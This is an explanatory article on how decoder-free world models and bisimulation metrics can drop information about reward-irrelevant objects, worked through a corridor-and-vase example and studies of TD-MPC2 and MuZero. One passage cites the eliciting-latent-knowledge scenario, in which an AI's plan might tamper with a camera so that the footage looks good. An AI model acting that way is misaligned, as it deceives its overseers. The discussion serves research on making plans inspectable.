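# Loss of reward-irrelevant object information in decoder-free and bisimulation-based world models

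## What are a decoder-free world model and a reward-irrelevant object?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an agent's actions. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to plan, by trying out actions in the model before taking any in the real environment, or to train a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. World models that work from camera images usually compress each image into a vector, the latent, and make predictions from it. Many are trained so that a second network, the decoder, can rebuild the image from the latent. Decoder-free models are trained without a loss (the quantity that training reduces) for rebuilding the image. Their latents only have to support predictions of reward, of value or of the next latent, so they may leave out other information. When the training signal is a reward, the obvious candidates for omission are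 reward-irrelevant objects, which have no bearing on that reward, although some of them matter a good deal to the people in the room.

### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP, with five parts (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R is the reward, a number the agent receives at each step, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

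For example, a robot is in a corridor of three cells, numbered 0, 1 and 2. At each step it either stays or moves forward. Cell 2 is the end of the corridor, so moving forward there changes nothing. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in cell 2 and nothing elsewhere. A vase in cell 1 breaks permanently when the robot leaves that cell. The state is the pair (position, vase intact or broken), so there are six states.

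Runs can begin in any of the six states, including the two or three that look odd, such as (2, intact), where somebody must have set the robot down beyond the vase. If every run began at (0, intact), the vase would always be broken by the time the robot reached cell 2, and anyone who knew the robot's position would also know whether the vase was broken.

### The parts of a world model

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, built a decoder-free model for continuous control, meaning tasks such as driving the joints of a simulated robot. It has five parts:

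- an encoder, z = h(s), which turns the observation into the latent z;
- latent dynamics, z′ = d(z, a), which predict the next latent from the present one and an action;
- a reward head, R(z, a), a small network that predicts the reward of the step;
- a value head, Q(z, a), which predicts the return from that point on;
- a policy prior, p(z), which proposes an action with a high predicted return.

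A decoder would be a sixth part, running from the latent back to the observation. Dreamer, a well-known family of world models, has one.

The planner in TD-MPC2 works as follows. It encodes the current observation once, which gives z₀. It then draws many candidate action sequences, and for each of them applies the dynamics over and over to get z₁, z₂, z₃. These are imagined latents: they come out of the model's own dynamics, for a future that has not happened. For a plan three steps long the score is

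R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + γ²R(z₂, a₂) + γ³Q(z₃, a₃).

The planner weights the sequences by their scores, draws new ones around the better ones, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. The robot carries out only the first action, then plans again from a new observation. The score does not include any images. In the corridor, the plan "forward, forward, stay" from cell 0 scores well because the model predicts reward in cell 2. The score also has no term for the state of the vase.

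Some decoder-free models also use no reward. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained only an encoder and a next-latent predictor, with about 15 million parameters in total, on recorded images and actions. Their model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns by predicting the latent of the next observation instead of the observation itself. To use it, a person supplies an image of the goal, the encoder turns the image into a latent, and the planner searches for actions whose final predicted latent is close to the goal's latent.

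Hansen and colleagues leave out the decoder because predicting raw observations far ahead is hard, and doing it well does not necessarily lead to good control. Their results support this choice. With one set of hyperparameters across 104 tasks, TD-MPC2 did better overall than the methods they compared it with, including DreamerV3.

Plans are harder for a person to inspect without a decoder. A decoder can turn each imagined latent into a picture, whereas a decoder-free model leaves the plan's future as a list of vectors. Someone could train a decoder afterwards on the trained model's latents, but it could reliably reconstruct only the information those latents already hold. Any other detail in the picture would be a guess based on the decoder's training data.

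### Reading a plan with a probe

A probe is a small model trained to predict one chosen property from the latents of a frozen, already trained encoder. Probes are usually linear, as *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) notes. In the corridor example, we would collect many observations for which the vase's state is recorded, encode them, and train a classifier to predict "intact" or "broken" from the latents. We would then test the classifier on latents it wasn't trained on.

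Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied this recipe to two world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Zhang froze the models, took 10,000 frames per game, and read the true positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory. Zhang then fitted two kinds of probe, a linear regression and a two-layer network, and scored them by R², the share of a quantity's variance that the probe explains (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the mean). For the IRIS model, the best linear probe for Breakout reached 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position, 0.58 for its vertical position and above 0.99 for the paddle. The same procedure on a model with random weights gave values below −1, so the IRIS scores reflect what the model learned in training. However, both world models learn to predict the screen itself, so their scores don't show what a decoder-free model would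 keep.

Probes can also decode future events. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used linear probes on an agent's activations to decode which squares the agent would step onto and which way it would push each box.

Doing this with a world model makes it possible to catch a bad plan before the robot carries it out. In an example from Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, a robot that pulls a mug too quickly from a cupboard may bring other dishes down with it. It is very hard to write a formula for "the dishes will fall", but easy to label pictures in which they have fallen. So they trained a classifier to recognise failures from latents, and used the world model's dynamics to find the latents from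 which failure was unavoidable. When a proposed action was about to lead to one of these, a backup policy took over. On a real robot arm, this filter kept an open bag of sweets from spilling while a person steered. They report that it cut safety failures by 63.6% compared with a policy trained by imitation.

This result strongly supports reading latents, but the two world models were favourable cases because task reward alone did not determine what they encoded. One had a reconstruction objective, and the other used DINO-WM, which builds on a frozen image encoder pretrained on general images.

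### What "reward-irrelevant" means

An object is reward-irrelevant if it has no effect on present or future reward under any sequence of actions. A causal graph makes this precise. It has a node for each variable at each time step, and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly influences the second. A variable is a causal ancestor of the reward if a path of arrows leads from it to present or future reward. An object is reward-irrelevant if none of its variables are causal ancestors of the reward.

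A representation needs to keep all of the reward's causal ancestors, not only its direct causes. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle et al., 2020) illustrates this with CartPole, a standard task in which a cart has to balance a pole. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward, but predicting the return also requires both velocities, because they affect where the cart and pole will be next. A representation that kept only the variables in the reward formula would not be enough for planning. In the paper's example of a dishwashing robot, the kitchen wallpaper doesn't affect the reward, even indirectly, so a representation can leave it out.

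In the corridor, the arrows run from position and action to the next position, and from position to reward. The vase's next state depends on its current state, the robot's position and the action. The vase's only outgoing arrow goes to its own next state, so the vase is not an ancestor of the reward. If its shards could puncture a wheel and strand the robot, the vase would be an ancestor, because it would affect later positions and, through them, the reward.

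Relevance here depends only on the causal graph and the written reward, not on how much people care about an object, so the wallpaper and the vase are equally irrelevant. If a penalty for broken vases is added to the reward, the vase becomes an ancestor of the reward, even though the corridor, the robot and the owner's feelings about the vase have not changed.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) apply this idea in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. They aim for latents that contain only the causal ancestors of the reward, so that clouds and buildings do not distract a driving policy. They expect a representation learned for walking to carry over to running, but not to picking up objects, because it will have ignored the objects. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the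 same rule to explicit lists of variables, keeping those that affect the reward directly or through the dynamics.

*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) instead keeps every variable that the agent can influence, plus any variables that influence those, and discards the rest. The robot can break the vase, so this rule keeps the vase whatever the task.

### The cell where side effects fall

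*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) divides information into four kinds, according to whether the agent can influence it and whether it influences the reward. In the paper's example, a person opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible. The curtain responds to the person's action and affects the light. The action also scares away a bird outside, but the bird doesn't affect the light. The weather affects the light, but the person can't influence it. A distant plane neither responds to the person nor affects the light.

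They then classify methods by which kinds of information each one keeps. One of these methods is bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if, for every action, they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent next states. Their own method has two variants.

| Kind of information | Example | Reconstruction | Bisimulation | Denoised MDP, first variant | Denoised MDP, second variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
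| Controllable, reward-relevant | curtain | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Controllable, reward-irrelevant | bird | keeps | drops | keeps | drops |
| Uncontrollable, reward-relevant | weather | keeps | keeps | drops | drops |
| Uncontrollable, reward-irrelevant | plane | keeps | drops | drops | drops |

These entries describe the theoretical formulations, and trained networks can depart from them. The weather can be dropped even though it affects the reward, because it changes the reward by the same amount whatever the person does, so the best action is the same in any weather.

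Wang and colleagues count everything outside the first row, including the vase and the bird, as a "noise distractor". For collecting reward, they are right, since knowing where the bird went doesn't improve any policy. However, their main experiments used the first variant, which keeps controllable things whether or not the reward depends on them, so it was not designed to discard the vase. The second variant took longer to train and sometimes performed worse.

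Most of what the safety literature calls a side effect is both controllable and reward-irrelevant. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. Such effects are controllable by definition, and they are reward-irrelevant if they don't interfere with the task. For example, a self-driving car that speeds through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian loses no travel time, so the splash doesn't change a reward based on travel time. The paper notes that side effects that stop the agent from finishing its task, and so do affect the reward, are relatively easy to identify. Those that don't interfere with the task are typically hard to foresee at design time. Some side effects are also irreversible, such as the paper's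 example of a broken vase, which is a good reason to detect them in prediction, before they happen.

### The vase in the latent

We can test whether the latent encodes the vase's condition by training a probe to predict from it whether the vase is broken. In the corridor, a robot that starts in front of an intact vase can't earn any reward without breaking it, so the robot has no better plan. But a person warned in time that the vase would break could veto the plan or move the vase.

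A well-known problem in AI alignment is very similar. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond by searching for actions whose predicted camera footage looks good. Since a plan might tamper with the camera, they want a "reporter", a second output attached to the predictor's internal state, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Their main difficulty is that the reporter may learn to give the answer a human would infer from the footage instead of the true one. They are confident that the predictor's internal state contains the truth, because a predictor with no information about the tampering could not have predicted the footage correctly. This argument relies on the predictor having to produce footage. A model that only has to predict reward can do so perfectly with no information about the vase.

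If the trace is missing from the latent, no probe can recover it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) make this point about safety filters in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. These filters use a latent and a proposed action to decide whether to allow the action. If the encoder gives two states the same latent, every such filter treats them alike. When the action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, the filter must be wrong about one of them, and a better classifier does not help. The filter can still refuse every unsafe action, but only by also refusing the safe ones it cannot distinguish from them. Similarly, if (2, intact) and (2, broken) share a latent in the corridor, a probe cannot tell them apart.

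Mootz and colleagues also distinguish information missing from the camera image from information the encoder discards. If the corridor's camera shows the robot and vase clearly, information about the vase can be lost in only two places. The encoder may drop it from the latent of the present observation, or the dynamics may fail to carry it forward, so that the imagined latent for cell 2 has no record of the break. Whether it is lost in either place depends on what the training objective trains the networks to keep.

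## How little must a model keep to plan well for one reward?

A robot in the corridor earns the most reward by moving forward at every step, so it could act well with no latent. A planner needs slightly more, because it compares action sequences by their predicted returns. With γ = 0.9, the best return for a robot already in cell 2 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From cell 1 it is 9, and from cell 0 it is 8.1. A latent that records only the robot's cell is enough to compute these returns, and it holds no information about the vase.

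### A hierarchy of latents

Training objectives differ in how much information they demand of a latent. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, put these demands in order, extending an ordering that Li, Walsh and Littman published in 2006 for environments whose full state the agent can see. They work with conditions on the encoder φ, where z = φ(s):

- reward prediction: E[r | s, a] = R(φ(s), a), so the latent and the action are enough to give the expected reward;
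- next-latent prediction: P(z′ | s, a) = P(z′ | φ(s), a), so the full state adds nothing to a prediction of the next latent;
- next-observation prediction: P(o′ | s, a) = P(o′ | φ(s), a), the same condition with the next observation o′ in place of the next latent;
- observation reconstruction: o = ψ(φ(s)) for some decoder ψ.

Next-latent prediction is useful only when combined with another condition, such as reward prediction. Without one, a model could encode every state as the same latent and predict the next latent perfectly.

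An observation-predictive latent can be used to predict the reward and the next observation. It must also be possible to compute the new latent from the old one, the action and the new observation, which matters mainly when the camera shows only part of the state. A self-predictive latent can be used to predict the reward and the next latent. A latent is sufficient for the optimal value if any two states that share it have the same Q∗(s, a) for every action, where Q∗(s, a) is the best return available after taking action a in state s. In an appendix, Ni and colleagues add a still weaker level, which only requires states with the same latent to share a best action.

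Each level implies the ones below it. If a latent predicts the next observation, and the next latent can be computed from the current latent and that observation, then the current latent also predicts the next latent. If a latent predicts both the next latent and the reward, we can compute the expected return of any plan from the starting latent by chaining the predictions and adding up the rewards. A latent that determines Q∗ also determines the best action, which is the one with the highest Q∗.

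The corridor shows that none of the implications holds in reverse. A latent that records only the robot's position is self-predictive, because it predicts the reward and the next position, but it can't predict the next camera image, which shows whether the vase is intact. A latent that records the position everywhere, but the vase's state only when the robot is in cell 1, is sufficient for the optimal value but isn't self-predictive. A robot that moves forward from cell 0 arrives at either "cell 1, intact" or "cell 1, broken", and the latent for cell 0 doesn't determine which. A constant latent is enough to choose the best action, which is always "forward", but not to compute the values 8.1, 9 and 10.

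Ni and colleagues also prove that if a latent is sufficient for the optimal value and predicts the next latent, it must predict the reward too. We can recover the reward by subtraction: R(z, a) = Q∗(z, a) − γ E[max Q∗(z′, a′)], with the maximum taken over the next action a′. In cell 2 this gives 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, which is correct. A method can therefore reach the self-predictive level without a reward head.

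| Level | What the latent must predict | Smallest latent in the corridor | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation-predictive | reward and next observation | position and vase | Dreamer |
| Self-predictive | reward and next latent | position | TD-MPC, deep bisimulation |
| Sufficient for the optimal value | best return after each action | position | MuZero (at least this level) |
| Sufficient for the optimal policy | best action | a constant | |

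Dreamer belongs at the top because it trains its latents on reward prediction, latent prediction and reconstruction. Ni and colleagues put a 2019 world model by Hafner and colleagues, who also developed Dreamer, at this level for the same reason. TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, trains on value, reward and the next latent. Deep bisimulation, which Zhang, McAllister and colleagues proposed for ignoring irrelevant details such as clouds and buildings, trains on the same three targets and adds another loss.

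MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, plans with a model trained to predict rewards, values and policies. Its loss has no term for the accuracy of the next latent, and Ni and colleagues list its level as unknown. The latent that records the vase only in cell 1 would satisfy MuZero's objective but not TD-MPC's. EfficientZero, a later variant of MuZero, adds a next-latent loss, which puts it at the self-predictive level with TD-MPC.

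### Required, permitted and penalised features

The levels in the table are minimums. A latent that records both the position and the vase meets every condition on the list, so a method's level doesn't determine whether its latent will still record the vase after training. That depends on how the objective affects information about the vase in particular.

An objective *requires* a feature if every latent that reaches the lowest possible loss encodes that feature. It *permits dropping* the feature if some of these latents encode it and others don't. It *penalises* the feature if none of them encode it.

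Reconstruction requires the latent to encode the vase's condition, since a decoder can't draw the vase correctly without it. TD-MPC's losses, taken as ideal objectives, allow the latent to drop this information. Deep bisimulation penalises keeping it, because its extra loss pulls the distance between two latents towards a bisimulation metric, which is zero for two states that differ only in the vase. Although TD-MPC and deep bisimulation share a row in the table, the vase's condition should be more likely to survive in TD-MPC's latents.

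When an objective allows a model to drop a feature but doesn't require it, whether training drops the feature probably depends on factors outside the objective, such as the size of the latent, the network's initial weights and how easily the encoder can separate the feature from others it needs.

An experiment by Ni and colleagues suggests the same thing. They added between 16 and 256 random numbers to the observations of simulated robots, which were already lists of numbers. They then compared three versions of one learning algorithm: one trained on value alone, one that also predicted the next latent, and one that also predicted the next observation. As the noise grew, the observation-predicting version lost performance much faster than the latent-predicting version, as expected, since its objective required it to model the noise. Surprisingly, the value-only version did worse than both,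 although nothing in its objective required it to represent the noise. Ni and colleagues measured returns rather than the contents of the latents, so the noise may have hurt performance in some way other than by being encoded there. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that value learning automatically filters out whatever is irrelevant.

Observation prediction did best on 20 grid-world tasks with clean observations and rare rewards. Designers may therefore have an engineering reason to keep an observation-prediction loss in some tasks, even if they don't care whether the model keeps information about reward-irrelevant objects such as vases.

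### Value-aware model learning

The usual way to train a transition model is maximum likelihood, which lowers the loss whenever the model gives more probability to what happened. Errors about the vase count as much as errors about position. A corridor model that always predicts the position correctly but gives the vase a 50% chance of being intact has an avoidable loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at every step.

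Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski proposed value-aware model learning in 2017 as an alternative. A value-based planner uses a transition model to average a value function over the possible next states. An error that leaves those averages unchanged does no harm to the plan. For a state s and action a, with true dynamics P and learned dynamics P̂, their loss is

ℓ(s, a) = max over V in 𝒱 of ( E[V(s′)] under P − E[V(s′)] under P̂ )².

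Here 𝒱 is a chosen class of value functions. For each function in 𝒱, we compare its average over the true next states with its average over the predicted ones. The loss ℓ is the largest squared difference between these two averages for any function in 𝒱. Training reduces the average of ℓ over recorded states and actions.

Suppose the robot moves forward from (1, intact). It arrives at (2, broken), but the model predicts (2, intact). If every function in 𝒱 depends on position alone, each gives these two states the same value and the loss is zero. The loss is positive if any function in 𝒱 gives them different values.

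The choice of 𝒱 thus determines whether the vase affects the loss. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this choice as a choice of distance between states. If 𝒱 contains every function whose value changes by at most C per unit of distance, then ℓ(s, a) = C²W₁², where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance we would have to move probability to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. If 𝒱 contains only some of these functions, C²W₁² is an upper bound on the loss. In the corridor, each distribution puts all its probability on one state, so W₁ is the distance between (2, intact) and (2, broken). This distance is positive if we measure it in pixels and zero if we measure it by differences in value.

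In 2018 Farahmand replaced the worst case over 𝒱 with the learning algorithm's current value function. This is easier to compute, but it constrains the model less. The value function for reaching cell 2 does not depend on the vase, but a broad class 𝒱 might include a function that does.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into an exact definition. It uses the Bellman operator of a policy π, which takes any function v of the state and returns a one-step look-ahead:

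T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ],

with the action A drawn from the policy and the next state S′ from the model. Starting from any v and applying the operator repeatedly, we approach v_π, the expected return of following π.

Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if their Bellman operators give the same result, T_π v = T̃_π v, for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱. The two models are interchangeable for a planner that uses only those policies and functions.

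We can now prove that a model may scramble the vase. Write the state as (x, y), where x is the position and y the condition of the vase. Let the scrambled model have the correct rewards and the correct position dynamics p(x′ | x, a), but draw the next condition of the vase from any distribution q at all, such as a coin flip. Take any function v that depends on position alone. The scrambled model's operator gives

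T̃_π v(x, y) = Σ_a π(a | x, y) [ r(x, a) + γ Σ_x′ p(x′ | x, a) Σ_y′ q(y′ | x, y, a, x′) v(x′) ].

Since v(x′) doesn't depend on y′, it comes out of the last sum, leaving probabilities that add up to 1. So q drops out, and the result is exactly T_π v(x, y). The two models are value equivalent for every function of position and every policy, including policies that depend on the vase. The same steps work if we take the maximum over actions instead of the average over π, so planning in the scrambled model produces the correct optimal values and the optimal plan.

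Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. Grimm and colleagues show that with |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the set of value-equivalent transition models has at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions. When m = |A| and k = |S|, the bound is zero and only the true model is left.

The corridor has six states and two actions, so there are 12 state–action pairs. A transition model has five free probabilities for each pair, or 60 in total. For the two policies "always stay" and "always forward", and the three independent functions that depend on position alone, the upper bound on how many numbers value equivalence leaves free is 6 × (12 − 6) = 36. The true figure is lower, because probabilities can't be negative and the robot's next position is certain. Only one number stays free for each pair, or 12 in total, and it is always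 the predicted probability that the vase will be intact, so a value-equivalent model can be wrong only about the vase.

Adding one more function, equal to 1 when the vase is intact and 0 when it is broken, fixes all 12 numbers and leaves only the true model. A reward for keeping the vase intact could supply such a function. One extra function is enough in this corridor, but in general far more are needed. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) notes that guaranteeing a unique model requires functions that span every possible function of the state, and as many independent policies as there are actions. That paper tries to recover an agent's world model from its Q-values, its policy and the reward, and assumes neither condition.

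The case for accepting this freedom rests on limited model capacity. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can pick a model that isn't value equivalent even when the available class contains one that is. This can happen when the class is too small to contain the true model, as any class would be for a real kitchen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a value-aware model as a task-relevant misspecification, correct about value even where it is wrong about the full distribution of observations. That trade is sensible for one fixed reward, but it causes difficulty when someone wants to use the same model to answer a different question.

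### Proper value equivalence

If 𝒱 contains every function of the state, only the true model satisfies the original definition. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by considering only functions that are value functions of some policy. A model is proper value equivalent with respect to Π if it gives every policy in Π its correct value, ṽ_π = v_π.

The scrambled model also passes this test for policies that ignore the vase. The value v_π of such a policy depends only on position, so the proof above gives T̃_π v_π = T_π v_π = v_π. Thus v_π is a fixed point of the scrambled model's operator. With γ below 1, the operator has only one fixed point, so ṽ_π = v_π. Grimm and colleagues prove a general version for any state that splits into a part that affects the values and a part that doesn't, using the background of an image as an example of the latter. They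 note that a model can give the irrelevant part arbitrary dynamics without affecting planning.

Returns are harder to predict for policies that depend on the vase. Suppose a robot leaves cell 0 only if the vase is intact. If the vase is broken, the robot stays there forever and earns nothing. But in a model that flips a coin at each step to decide whether the vase is intact, an intact vase soon appears and the robot leaves, so the model predicts a positive return when the true return is zero. Testing a model on every possible policy might therefore seem to force it to get the vase right.

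A model can value every policy in the corridor correctly without correctly predicting what happens to the vase. Suppose a model is correct except that the vase never breaks, so it stays as it was when the robot moves from cell 1 to cell 2. Once in cell 2, the robot collects 1 per step whatever it does and whatever it sees, so the condition of the vase there doesn't affect the return of any policy. The model gives the correct value even for policies that look at the vase. But a probe that read the model's predicted future perfectly would find an intact vase in cell 2, when in reality the robot would have just broken it.

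The robot's performance would not reveal the error either. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is proper value equivalent for all policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. They also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on a measure of proper value equivalence error, so MuZero is the natural place to look for these effects in practice. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) extends value-aware learning to models that output probabilities.

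### Inside trained MuZero models

MuZero has the same kinds of parts as TD-MPC2, but it chooses a move by running a tree search through imagined latents. During training, it follows a recorded sequence of actions for a few steps and compares its predicted rewards, values and policies with the recorded rewards and the results of its searches. It never compares an imagined latent with the latent of the real observation.

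Three groups have studied what this training produces. None set out to test a reward-irrelevant object such as the vase, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero agents on MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They used a latent of only four numbers and projected it onto three dimensions to plot it. Although MuZero had trained only on targets derived from reward, the latents recovered most of the true state space of position and velocity, with some regions stretched or compressed. Position and velocity both affect how soon the car reaches the top, so the value function requires both. MountainCar has no objects that are irrelevant to reward, so this result doesn't show whether value learning would preserve information about them.

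Their second finding matters more for interpreting a plan. They plotted one recorded run in latent space twice, once by encoding every real observation and once by encoding only the first and predicting the later latents with the dynamics network. The two paths diverged, and the predicted one appeared to occupy a completely different region. They saw this repeatedly. A probe trained on latents of real observations might therefore fail on predicted latents even if both contain the information, because the dynamics network may store it differently.

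De Vries and colleagues tried two extra losses to bring the paths together. One pulls imagined latents towards encoded ones, and the other decodes imagined latents back into observations. Both sped up learning on MountainCar, but neither helped on Cart Pole, which plain MuZero solved about 75% of the time. They also tested agents that saw real observations only at regular intervals and relied on the model in between. All the MountainCar agents coped with gaps of up to 10 steps. One agent with the latent-matching loss kept solving the task with gaps of up to 200 steps, but this result came from a single repetition.

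Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that matching imagined latents directly to encoded ones also preserves information that decisions don't need. Their method instead trains the Q-values computed from the imagined latent to agree with those computed from the encoded latent. By itself, this loss would let an imagined latent omit the vase even when the encoded latent includes it. However, they kept a latent-matching loss to stabilise early training, when value estimates are still poor, and that loss may preserve some of the information they consider unnecessary.

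He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) asked in *What model does MuZero learn?* whether MuZero's models are value equivalent. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, and compared the rewards each model predicted with those from the real environment. For an agent's own policy, the predictions were nearly perfect over short horizons, but the error grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested, which were 10 steps in the first two tasks and 5 in Breakout. They also tested every possible action sequence of 8 steps in Cart Pole and 4 steps in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the worse the model predicted its value.

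To test how much this mattered, He and colleagues removed the learned policy that steers the search towards familiar actions and replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model. The search still partly worked in Cart Pole, though much less well than with a perfect model. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. They suggest that MuZero succeeds partly because its policy keeps the search in regions where the model is accurate.

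In practice, then, trained models can keep less than the theoretical minimum. They can be wrong even about the rewards that their objective requires them to predict, and they are most often wrong about unusual plans. Someone who inspects a plan because it looks unusual would therefore be relying on the model's predictions where they are most likely to be wrong.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) give the most direct look at MuZero's latents in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and attached a decoder to turn latents back into boards and screens. The decoder reconstructed the boards accurately. Its Atari screens were rougher, and small moving objects were often blurred or missing, especially after many imagined steps.

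We can learn little from this about decoder-free training, because Guei and colleagues trained everything jointly on MuZero's own losses plus the reconstruction loss, which had a weight of 1 for the board games and 25 for the Atari games. They describe no step that stops the decoder's gradient from reaching the encoder, so the reconstruction loss almost certainly shaped the latents. Their objective requires the model to keep visible features, including those that don't affect reward, which plain MuZero can discard. For the Atari games, they also added a loss that aligns imagined latents with encoded ones.

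An object's absence from a decoded picture is weak evidence that the latent lacks it. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball, even from the latent of the current screen. Yet the agent averaged 359 points, which would be very hard without tracking the ball. The most likely explanation is that the latent held information about the ball but the decoder left it out, perhaps because a few pixels contribute so little to the reconstruction loss.

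The on-screen score is the closest thing to a vase in these games, because it changes as the agent plays but has little or no effect on later rewards. The decoded score tended to blur after several imagined steps, but so did the paddle in Breakout and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman, which matter a lot to the reward. The blurring therefore doesn't show that the model dropped the score because it was irrelevant.

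Results from Gomoku show more clearly that a model can keep value information while losing other detail. The search sometimes continues past the end of a game and simulates moves that could never happen. The decoded boards for these positions are blurry, but the predicted values stay accurate for about 10 steps beyond the end.

Reconstruction had little consistent effect on how well the agents played. With the decoder, the Go agent was about 89 points stronger and the Gomoku agent about 49 points stronger on the Elo scale, a standard rating of playing strength. Ms. Pacman scores rose from 3,733 to 4,529, while Breakout scores fell from 383 to 359 and Pong scores barely changed. Guei and colleagues also varied the weight of the reconstruction loss in Breakout from 1 to 35. The decoded screens were mostly wrong at weights of 15 or less and substantially better at 25 or more, but the average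 score stayed between 331 and 384 with no clear trend.

The poorer reconstructions at a low reconstruction-loss weight may mean that the latents held less of the screen. But that weight also scales the decoder's own training signal, so the decoder may have learned less from latents that held just as much. Training a fresh decoder or probe on the frozen latents of a plain MuZero agent could separate the two explanations.

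## Why does bisimulation merge states that differ only in an object the reward ignores?

Bisimulation groups states into classes whose members, for every action, give the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each class. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) describes a simple procedure for finding these classes. The procedure starts with every state in one class, then splits a class whenever two of its members differ in reward or in their probability of reaching some class, until there is nothing left to split.

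In the corridor, the first split separates cell 2, where the reward is 1 per step, from cells 0 and 1, where it is 0. The next split separates cell 1 from cell 0, because moving forward reaches cell 2 only from cell 1. That leaves three classes, one for each cell, and each contains an intact state and a broken state. These two states give the same reward, and each action takes both to the same class, so the procedure stops.

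Bisimulation starts with all states merged and separates two of them only if their difference eventually affects the reward. If a vase changes neither the reward nor a robot's next position, as in this example, states that differ only in the vase stay merged.

### A distance between states

Exact equivalence is a brittle notion. If a broken vase cost a millionth of a point per step, every class in the corridor would split in two, although almost nothing about the task would have changed. Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance, the bisimulation metric. For two states s and t it is

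d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ (1 − c) |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c W₁(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ].

The first term compares the immediate rewards, and the second compares the distributions over next states with the Wasserstein distance W₁, as in value-aware model learning. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Because W₁ depends on d, the definition is recursive. We can solve it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until they converge.

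In the corridor, each action leads to exactly one next state, so W₁ is the distance between the two next states. We set c = 0.9 and compare two states with the robot in the same cell, one where the vase is intact and one where it is broken.

If the reward ignores the vase, the distance starts at zero and stays there.

Now suppose a broken vase lowers the reward by 0.01 per step. The first application of the formula gives a distance of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The second gives 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0019, and with repeated application the distance converges to 0.001 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.01.

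Suppose instead that the reward ignores the vase, but the shards stop the robot from getting from cell 1 to cell 2. If the vase is intact, a robot in cell 1 can move to cell 2 and earn 1 per step, but if it is broken, the robot is stuck in cell 1 and earns nothing. The distance between being in cell 2 and being stuck in cell 1 is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. One step earlier, in cell 1, the distance between the intact-vase and broken-vase states is therefore 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and in cell 0 it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

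| Corridor | Robot in cell 0 | Robot in cell 1 | Robot in cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward ignores the vase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A broken vase costs 0.01 per step | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Breaking the vase costs 1, once | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shards block the way to cell 2 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

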